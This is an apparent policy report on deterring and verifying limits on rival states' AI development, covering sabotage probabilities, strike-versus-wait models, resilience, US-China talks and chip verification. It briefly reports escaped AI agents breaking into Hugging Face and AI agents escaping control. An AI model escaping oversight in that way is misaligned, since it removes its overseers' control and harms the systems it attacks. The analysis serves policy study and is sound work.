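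Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The probability of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

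Delaney describes this 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. On his own definitions, that chance should be higher, because the attacks have already caused such a delay by the end of the second step, which has a probability of 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that this happens and the United States then gives way. Neither figure includes the case in which the threat works without China having to carry it out, which would be the most successful form of deterrence. Delaney does note that Washington might decide not to race, or at least not visibly, if it expected China to attack and expected to have to give in afterwards.

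Readers who commented on IAPS's review disagreed about whether these figures were too low or too high. One put the combined probability at about 60 per cent for mild sabotage but thought missile strikes unlikely. This reader argued that China could want to weaken American projects or steal from them merely to keep up, without believing that superintelligence would be decisive. Another doubted that elderly party officials would be confident enough in such an outlandish danger to risk a war, especially while Chinese technology companies kept assuring them that they were only slightly behind. The two views are compatible, because China could sabotage American projects at a low level for years without ever trying to force the United States to stop.

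Whether the United States would back down is at least as uncertain. Delaney argues that American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably offer to restrain its own AI in exchange. But Washington might think China was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Wildeford and Delaney add that political opponents could describe any settlement as surrender to blackmail, even if it was in the country's interest.

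Events since 2025 give little sign that MAIM is already restraining anyone. OpenAI openly plans to build an automated AI researcher, although that would bring it close to the red line that Hendrycks proposed. No government is known to have threatened to sabotage a rival's project for getting too close to superintelligence, and MIRI asks why states have not gone further than export controls. Successful sabotage might stay secret, but a threat that developers have not noticed cannot be deterring them. Governments may also not yet think the technology is dangerous enough, in which case the threats may come later.

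### Would it be a good thing?

Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to a nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or nobody interferes and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. How good the last two are depends on whether researchers have learned to control a superintelligence by then, and on how much one cares who shares in the result.

An example with invented numbers shows why Washington and Beijing might judge MAIM differently. A nuclear war, or a superintelligence that nobody can control, counts as 0. A future dominated by the United States is worth 100 to Washington, and one shared with China is worth 80. Researchers have a 50 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe in a race and a 70 per cent chance if a slowdown gives them more time. Racing is then worth 50 to Washington (50 per cent of 100), and a successful slowdown is worth 56 (70 per cent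 of 80). Washington should prefer MAIM only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below about 11 per cent.

If Beijing values a future dominated by the United States at only 20 and a shared one at 80, racing is worth 10 to it and a slowdown 56. It should therefore prefer MAIM unless the chance of nuclear war exceeds about 82 per cent. A state that expects to lose a race will tolerate far more danger to prevent it than one that expects to win.

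This assumes that the race itself carries no risk of nuclear war, which makes racing look better than it is. If that risk were 10 per cent, racing would be worth 45 to Washington, and the highest risk it should accept from MAIM would rise to about 20 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for a state that cares only about itself. People who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The table shows what one state gets in each case, first on that view and then after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for the dangers of a race and the chance that winning would not bring dominance.

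| | As supporters of racing see it | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

After the adjustment, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. The threat of sabotage could remove this remaining reason to race. If it lowered the value of racing by more than 1, each state would do better to hold back whatever the other did. On the view of those who favour racing, the threat would have to lower that value by more than 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as rankings, so these thresholds merely illustrate the logic.

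They consider deterrence worth pursuing in some circumstances, especially given strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was close. It would slow the most advanced projects and give researchers and governments more time to prepare. They are less sure about its overall effect on safety, because states locked in mutual sabotage might train AI systems to outwit and overpower an enemy, and such systems could be harder to control. They cannot say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and they would prefer that states cooperate instead of relying on either.

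Supporters and critics of such threats also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage another state's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance is behaving coercively and that its rivals are defending themselves. Their answer is persuasive if the project is a bid for dominance, but Rehman and colleagues' description is better if a rival has mistaken a commercial project for one. The governments concerned may disagree about which it is.

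Other critics of MAIM want to change or replace it. MIRI prefers an earlier red line, under which states would prevent advanced AI altogether instead of interrupting it near the end. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits, and thinks threats would work better alongside inducements, such as a credible promise to share those benefits.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States would also protect its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks firm agreement on red lines and the escalation ladder. It would leave open the possibility of an American victory, which MAIM would give up by preserving today's balance of power. China would then have more to fear from waiting and would find it harder to judge how long it could safely wait.

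Two of the RAND critics have since proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack. Greater resilience would weaken MAIM, because a rival can't deter a project it no longer expects to be able to stop.

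### When sabotage stops working

MAIM is weakest when one side expects its ability to sabotage the other to decline. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's project will lead to dominance, and that in a year it will know for certain whether it will, while there is still time to act. It has ruled out bombing. As in the earlier example, covert sabotage works 30 per cent of the time and adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a major war, and domination by the rival and a major war each count as a loss of 100.

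If the government acts today, it averts an expected loss of 6 but adds one of 3, for a net gain of 3. If it waits, it will act only if the project turns out to be dangerous, the chance of which is one in five. If sabotage still worked 30 per cent of the time next year, waiting would be worth 0.2 × (30 − 3) = 5.4, so the government should wait.

Suppose the rival is improving its security, and the government expects sabotage to have only a 10 per cent chance of success next year. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 1.4, while acting today is still worth 3, so the government should sabotage the project now even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. With these numbers, it should act early whenever it expects the chance of success to fall below 18 per cent.

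Nuclear-armed states avoid this problem as long as their weapons are well hidden. A submarine that an enemy cannot find this year will probably still be hard to find next year, so its owner loses nothing by waiting. Vulnerable nuclear forces create the same pressure to act early that the players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise felt as they lost access to Chinese networks.

A developer that expects early sabotage has a reason to improve its security quickly and in secret, which gives its rival a reason to act even sooner. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortification. But a state would have to trust that its rival was also following the advice, and hidden improvements in software security are much harder to detect than a tunnel.

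A government that had not ruled out bombing could wait to see whether the project was dangerous. If, as before, bombing worked half the time and added 15 percentage points to the chance of a major war, waiting would be worth 0.2 × (50 − 15) = 7, more than immediate sabotage. The government would no longer feel rushed, but its threat would depend on missiles.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that hacking and covert sabotage could stop working. Important projects will probably become more secure, and AI systems may soon find and repair software faults faster than foreign hackers can exploit them. Only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable. For instance, a government might wrongly believe that its rival was training its most advanced system in a particular building, and fire on it.

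Hendrycks and Khoja recognise a version of this danger, writing that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They argue that this danger exists in any race and is therefore a reason to adopt MAIM's stabilising measures. It is equally a reason to doubt that MAIM would last, because MAIM depends on these countries keeping that hope.

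Threatening sabotage could lead to a faster race rather than war. A reader of IAPS's review expects several years of low-level sabotage, after which China might find American projects too well protected and decide it would do better to speed up its own. The two countries would then be racing in earnest, with better security and less knowledge of each other's progress than when they started.

Cheaper training would also weaken the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotage cannot permanently hold back improvements in algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any single large site. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million after five years. A state could do that in a building nobody would notice. It would still need far more chips to run many copies of the finished model, so rivals might still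 have a target.

Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect MAIM to serve for only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. A government relying on MAIM would therefore need to negotiate limits while its threat of sabotage was still believable. A rival that saw the threat weakening would have a reason to let the talks drag on.

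## Making attack less tempting through restraint, resilience and communication

A government can make its AI project a less tempting target without threatening its rival's project or waiting for a treaty. Using the terms of the inequality for a limited strike, it can reduce the chance that a strike would work (s), reduce the loss its rival expects from being overtaken (L), or increase the losses the rival expects from attacking (e, W and k). It can also try to correct the rival's mistakes about how close the project is to dominance (q).

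### Surviving an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. They see serious danger in an all-out race between states that believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want American leaders to avoid a disaster and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

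Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-improving AI weapons. Resilience lowers s for a state considering an attack on the United States. The countermeasures lower L for the United States itself, because a government that expects to cope with a Chinese AGI has less reason to bomb the laboratory building it. Lowering L would be especially useful if, as Burdette and Demelash think, the more likely attacker is a state defending its monopoly. The strategy's weakness is that the countermeasures would probably not be ready if AGI brought a decisive advantage within months.

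Resilience can mean spare capacity, air defence, stronger buildings or dispersal, and these work better together. In the earlier example, the project needs four of its five sites to stay on schedule, and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one. Air defences would cut this chance to 40 per cent, and the company could also build two spare sites. The example assumes that putting the project behind schedule is enough to prevent dominance, and that the losses and the added risk of war are unchanged.

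| Protection | Chance that the attack delays the project (s) | Chance of dominance above which attacking is worthwhile (q) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 15% |
| Two spare sites | 97% | 16% |
| Air defences | 66% | 23% |
| Both | 29% | 52% |

Spare sites hardly help while the attacker can destroy most of its targets. The 40 per cent figure may be optimistic, since enough Ukrainian drones got past Russian air defences to close large data centres. Air defences also do nothing against sabotaged software. To recover from that, a company needs separate backups and engineers who can find the fault.

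### When protection looks like preparation

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying AI projects because a rival might see spare sites and air defences as preparations to seize a decisive lead. That suspicion would be reasonable, since adding two spare sites to five gives a company 40 per cent more computing power, and outsiders could not be sure the spares would stay idle.

American and Soviet leaders faced a similar problem with missile defence. Each side feared that the other might strike first, destroy most of its missiles on the ground and shoot down the few it fired in return. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide defences and let each country protect only two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they agreed to reduce this to one area. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the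 United States defended a field of missile silos in North Dakota but shut the system down within months of finishing it.

The two rivals had agreed to stay vulnerable because each feared what the other might do from behind a shield. Both could still strengthen their silos and hide their submarines, since weapons that survive an attack make it pointless to strike first. A government could try to follow the same principle with AI by protecting military computing and the systems that hospitals and banks depend on, while leaving its most advanced research project as exposed as before. This is difficult because chips that serve a hospital can be switched to training a new model the next day.

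The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is also a weaker precedent than it looks. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, each could already destroy the other, so neither gave up a lead. If the United States left its AI project exposed, it would give China a way to stop the project. Satellites could check compliance with much of the treaty, and in 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated it, but no satellite can see how well a company protects its software. The treaty also lasted only as long as both sides wanted it. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller states, and Vladimir Putin cited that decision in 2018 when he presented Poseidon and other new weapons.

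### Promising not to crush a rival

Resilience does not reduce a rival's fear of being dominated. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They think this would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a near-equal power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They also note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning a war.

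The reassurance need not be complete. In the earlier example, a rival that put q at 0.5 could avert an expected loss of 25 by striking, while the strike itself would bring an expected loss of 15. This assumed that a dominant state was certain to inflict the full loss on the rival. If the rival thought this only 60 per cent likely, and expected no harm otherwise, the averted loss would fall to 15 and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Covert sabotage brings a much smaller expected loss, so the rival would have to put the chance as low as 20 per cent before giving that up too.

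Patell and Guest make a similar argument without numbers. Other governments do not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one or whether it would abuse that advantage, so a little more reassurance might be enough to dissuade them from attacking. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

Even so, any American promise faces the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge may be replaced, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

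They find that a government cannot solve the power shift problem simply by spending money to show its good faith. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a restrained government. An aggressive government gains the same 20 plus the chance to crush its rival, worth another 100. It would pay any sum that the restrained one would, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces. To be useful, a penalty has to fall only on a government that breaks its word, and in this example it would have to be more than 100.

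**Public promises and diplomacy** are easy to offer. Breaking a public promise would damage a government's reputation, but American voters might not mind if the United States gained by it, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion. Regular talks would at least let other governments notice if American aims were changing, and let American officials learn whether anyone believed their assurances.

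**New laws** would cost little money but require a great deal of political effort. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force against another state, and could tighten the rules that let them delay reporting covert operations. Patell and Guest cite three earlier bills to reform war powers, none of which Congress enacted. One of them covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a sudden attack by AI weapons might involve no troops and end sooner. The Pentagon could also open its most secret weapons programmes to more members of Congress and declare that it would use AI-derived weapons only against aggression, though other governments might then conclude that such weapons were on the way.

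**Restraint in the AI systems** would be hard for outsiders to check. Developers write specifications of how their models should behave, and could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. But training does not make models follow their specifications reliably, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo much of the training. Limits built into the chips might be harder to remove, but could take several years to develop. A rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without these limits, and that a model doing permitted research would not help to invent a weapon.

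**Deposits** could impose a heavier penalty. The United States might keep a large stock of AI chips in a country it did not control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This would deter an attack only if the United States valued the chips more than crushing the rival. An overwhelmingly powerful United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to attack two places at once. Choosing a host would be difficult. American companies already plan to use chips in the UAE, but China might doubt that a country with American forces on its soil would seize them.

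Patell and Guest also discuss **weapons that can fire only in response to an attack**, and a system that would **automatically destroy or lock important American assets** if the United States struck first. They compare the restriction on the weapons to the locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons, though those locks restrain individuals rather than whole armed forces. Both ideas, like the deposits, depend on technical work that nobody has done. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and are not sure that it should.

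The measures a government could adopt soon are generally the easiest to reverse. They would do little to calm a rival that was certain it was about to be crushed, but China's leaders seem far from certain of that.

### Assurance instead of threats

Michael Mazarr suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, his alternative to MAIM, that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Because neither trusts the other enough to rely on such a promise, the United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind and, most importantly in his view, make both its AI industry and its society harder to disrupt.

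He thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction discouraged both superpowers from striking first, whereas under MAIM each side is ready to do so. He adds that a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival attacked, so the threat might encourage it to hurry.

Mazarr's case depends on AI advancing in many small steps and faster in some fields than in others. Like Fearon, he expects AI's inventions to take time to put into use, so he foresees no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. He worries more about a series of smaller dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Bombing another country's data centres would not remove these dangers, but better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help against them and against a foreign attack.

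If progress were sudden, his promises would become less reliable just when they mattered most. He accepts that leaders who expected a rapid shift in power might try to undermine each other's AI. Beijing could also see the precautionary investment he recommends as racing. Resilience would be more reliable, because it makes an attack less likely to succeed, whatever the attacker believes about AI.

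### Punishing an attacker

A government could also threaten to punish anyone who attacked its AI projects. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important measure for making AI more secure. The strategy would consist of clear government policies to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Those consulted rated at least six other measures as more cost-effective. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business, but does not list the deterrence strategy among them.

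Part of such a strategy would have to be public, because a threat can only deter those who know about it. The government might announce which assets it would defend and what responses it would consider, from sanctions to force. It would want to keep other parts classified, such as how it traces attacks and which of an attacker's systems it could reach.

The threat of punishment raises the attacker's expected losses, but how much depends heavily on whether the victim can identify the attacker. In the earlier example, sabotaging a project with q at 0.5 had a net value of 12. If the victim had an even chance of identifying the saboteur, the punishment would have to do the saboteur more than 24 in harm to deter the sabotage. With a one-in-four chance, it would have to do more than 48, about half the harm of a major war. Few governments would believe a threat to punish a spoiled training run that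 severely, so better investigation might deter more sabotage than harsher threats.

A government that publicly threatens to retaliate could also feel bound to do so over an accident. Promising to defend private laboratories could strengthen the impression abroad that they are an arm of the state. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers already linking private laboratories to the state after AlphaGo, a program from Google's British laboratory DeepMind, mastered the board game Go.

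### The incident channel and the dialogue

Communication is meant to stop governments from attacking by mistake. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials expected the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have presumably considered this and may say less as a result.

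In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has given the fullest American account of what US-China talks on AI would cover. He suggested that the two governments could discuss AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that the governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

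China calls the same talks an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. Its foreign ministry presents them as a step towards a fairer global system centred on the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Although both governments agree that they should talk, they disagree about what the talks should lead to.

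It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. If the White House counts that meeting as the exchange, the two sides met the deadline. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials or technical experts.

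After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this "very important", but VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The agreement would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would not rule out a preventive strike on an AI project, because human leaders would order such a strike.

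The incident channel is more relevant to that danger, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel would be most useful if escaped AI agents, like those that broke into Hugging Face, attacked a Chinese target, because Washington could quickly tell Beijing that a test had gone wrong. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Beijing would be more likely to believe Washington if it had a record of reporting embarrassing incidents, including some that Beijing had not noticed.

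The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear accidents. American experience with China has been less encouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Relations could also sour before the channel is working. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect these restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The restrictions could also persuade Beijing that it is falling further behind, the fear most likely to make an attack look worthwhile.

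### Choosing between the measures

The table compares the measures for a state that wants to protect its own project. The entries on speed and cost are rough judgements.

| Measure | What it changes | Speed | Cost | Does the rival have to trust the state? | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups and spare capacity | Lowers s | Months for backups, years for new sites | Low for backups, tens of billions of dollars for a frontier site | No | Spare sites look like extra capacity for a race |
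| Air defence and stronger buildings | Lowers s and raises k | Months to years | High | No | The rival may attack before the work is finished |
| Promises, laws and rules for AI models | Lowers L | Weeks to years | Little money, much political effort | Yes, a great deal | Rules for new weapons suggest that they are coming |
| Chips held abroad, or weapons that cannot strike first | Lowers L | Many years | Very high | Less, if it can check them | The host may misuse the chips, or the weapons may fail |
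| Threats to punish attackers | Raises e, W and k | Months | Low until someone tests them | No, but it must believe the threat | The state may feel bound to retaliate for an accident |
| Incident channel | Corrects q after a false alarm and lowers e | Months | Very low | Some | A false message could cover a real attack |

Backups and the incident channel are the best places to start because they are cheap, quick to set up and useful even if AGI never arrives. Large spare sites and heavy fortifications are harder to justify unless the state can show what it is using them for. Companies will probably pay for protection against theft and ordinary failures, but not for enough spare capacity to survive a war, so governments would have to fund or require it.

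Two modest measures can together deter a strike that neither would deter alone. In the earlier example, striking would avert an expected loss of 25 for the rival but cause it an expected loss of 15. If better backups cut the strike's chance of success from 50 to 35 per cent, the averted loss falls to 17.5. If reassurance instead persuades the rival that its chance of being crushed by a dominant state is 80 per cent rather than 100, the averted loss falls to 20. Both figures are still above 15, so the rival attacks in either case. With both measures, the averted loss is 14, and the rival does better to wait.

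## Verifying limits on AI development

Backups, promises and an incident channel all leave a state free to build the system its rival fears. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, and each could verify the other's compliance, neither would have to expect the sudden shift in power that makes attacking look better than waiting. A verified limit would also reduce the commitment problem by keeping either state from becoming far stronger than the other.

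Imperfect inspections could still prevent a strike. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington is secretly breaking a limit, and that the secret project would lead to dominance. If inspectors who catch 80 per cent of violations and never raise a false alarm find nothing, Beijing's estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. In the earlier example of a limited strike, bombing was worthwhile only above 30 per cent, so Beijing would hold off. Inspectors would have to catch at least 57 per cent of violations to bring the estimate below 30 per cent, and about 89 per cent to bring it below 10 per cent, where covert sabotage also stops being worthwhile.

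The most detailed plan for such limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while companies kept running existing AI systems. The plan goes much further than most arms control, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest that governments start with milder steps, such as telling each other about large training runs in advance. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in 2026 could at most begin these steps. But even a modest agreement would have to settle most of the practical questions that the draft tries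 to answer.

### Choosing what to limit

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI. Ideally, governments would limit what the AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
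| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, to improve a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at a level that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3×10²⁴ operations. They set it this low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms will let later developers do more with the same number of operations. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

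A limit on operations would not stop researchers from finding more efficient ways to train AI. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips. This research ban is probably the hardest part for governments to accept, and it would be much harder for inspectors to check than a count of chips.

A limit on training would also not cover what finished models do. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much by themselves. But they said that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would have to control how developers ran models as well as how they trained them. Anthropic claims that Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's research, which suggests that this point may be close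 and that negotiators in 2027 could not safely assume that running old models was harmless.

### Declaring sites and chips

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to register every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers, and governments would update it every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count as working until officials certified its destruction, since someone might otherwise report it broken and repair it elsewhere.

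Owners could keep their chips. Those with large data centres would leave them in place and accept monitoring, while those with small clusters might have to move them into larger buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Chip accounting is among the verification tools closest to ready, because it relies on sales records, inspections and ordinary law enforcement. It would work best for new chips. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few factories could count most AI chips before anyone had a chance to hide them, although they would also need access to China's growing domestic suppliers.

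Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. The Chinese government may not know where they all are, so an incomplete Chinese register would not prove bad faith.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because it makes most of the chips but China would not accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States.

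### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to establish whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run.

| Tool | How it works | Readiness in 2025–26 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | People and sealed cameras watch the site continuously | Ready; the IAEA runs over 1,400 cameras | They see the machines but not the computation |
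| Power, heat and network meters | Training leaves a different pattern from other work | Researchers have tested some on single chips and in simulations | An operator may disguise the pattern |
| Slow cables between chips | Training needs much faster links than running a finished model | Simple in principle | Newer training methods need less communication |
| Repeating declared work | Inspectors rerun a sample of jobs and compare the results | Needs development | Inspectors need the code, the data and a computer that both sides trust |
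| Features built into chips | The chip records or restricts what it does | Years away in secure form | A state may tamper with the chip |
| AI inspectors | An AI examines the work and reports only a verdict | An idea | Someone has to check the AI |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, although the vast majority of the methods need years of research. In the meantime, states could use cruder methods. Under MIRI's draft, if inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off. An agreement would therefore still be possible with immature tools, but it would be more expensive because more chips would have to stand idle. Few companies or governments would accept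 that cost for long, so the survey urges governments to start early on slow projects such as data centres that both sides trust and chips that can run models but not train them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how chips might certify their own work. An operator loading a job declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the chips will keep the model, the training data and the users' data. Software then compares this declaration with the code and with what the chips do. It can also check whether the model has properties the agreement requires, such as having passed certain safety tests.

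A cheat could get round this by mixing certified chips with ordinary ones that exchanged data without recording it, or by using a tampered central processor to give a certified chip instructions that left no record. Inspectors would therefore still have to examine the hardware. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later they knew of no significant progress, so they thought nearly all of that time was still needed. Fitting the features to existing chips might then take another one or two years.

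An AI inspector would spare each side from having foreigners read its code. Both governments would first examine the inspector's software and install it on a sealed computer. The software would check the developer's model and records, report only whether they complied, and then erase all the data it had read. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar equipment for nuclear inspections, which would measure the plutonium in a weapon component behind a barrier and show inspectors only a red or green light. They built prototypes, but no treaty has used them.

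An AI's abilities are also much harder to judge than a quantity of plutonium, and a clever developer might fool the inspector. Even if the inspector correctly reported a violation, but then destroyed the evidence, the accused government would deny everything, and other states would have little reason to impose sanctions or take stronger action.

### Searching for hidden sites

A government that meant to cheat would probably avoid the declared sites. Satellites and power records already help outsiders find large data centres, and an agreement would make the search easier because each government would promise not to hide anything from the other's satellites. Each government's own tax officials, police and electricity companies would also help to look. Inspectors could visit aluminium smelters, for instance, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. Scher and colleagues think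 that a cluster of 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

A government with credible information about a suspicious site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

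As drafted, this procedure has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each refuse an inspection of their own territory. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, and those two countries are its first two members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft partly relies, handles this better, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. However, no member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse each other formally even when the rules make an inspection hard to block.

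People who work on a secret project could also report it. The draft would give them and their families asylum, protect them from punishment and cancel any contract that required silence. If 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 92 per cent. If only 50 people know, the chance falls to about 22 per cent.

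Governments can lower the odds that an insider exposes a secret programme by choosing loyal staff and frightening the rest. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments suspected the programme but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

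The disappearance of researchers from public view may also reveal a secret AI project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview many of these people and track where they work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

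### How long a cheat would need

How quickly inspectors must find a hidden project depends on its breakout time, the time a state that breaks the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. Suppose that capability takes a training run of 5×10²⁶ operations, close to published estimates for the largest runs of 2025. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4×10¹⁴. With 10,000 hidden chips, the run would take 1.25×10⁸ seconds, or about four years. With 100,000, it would take about 145 days.

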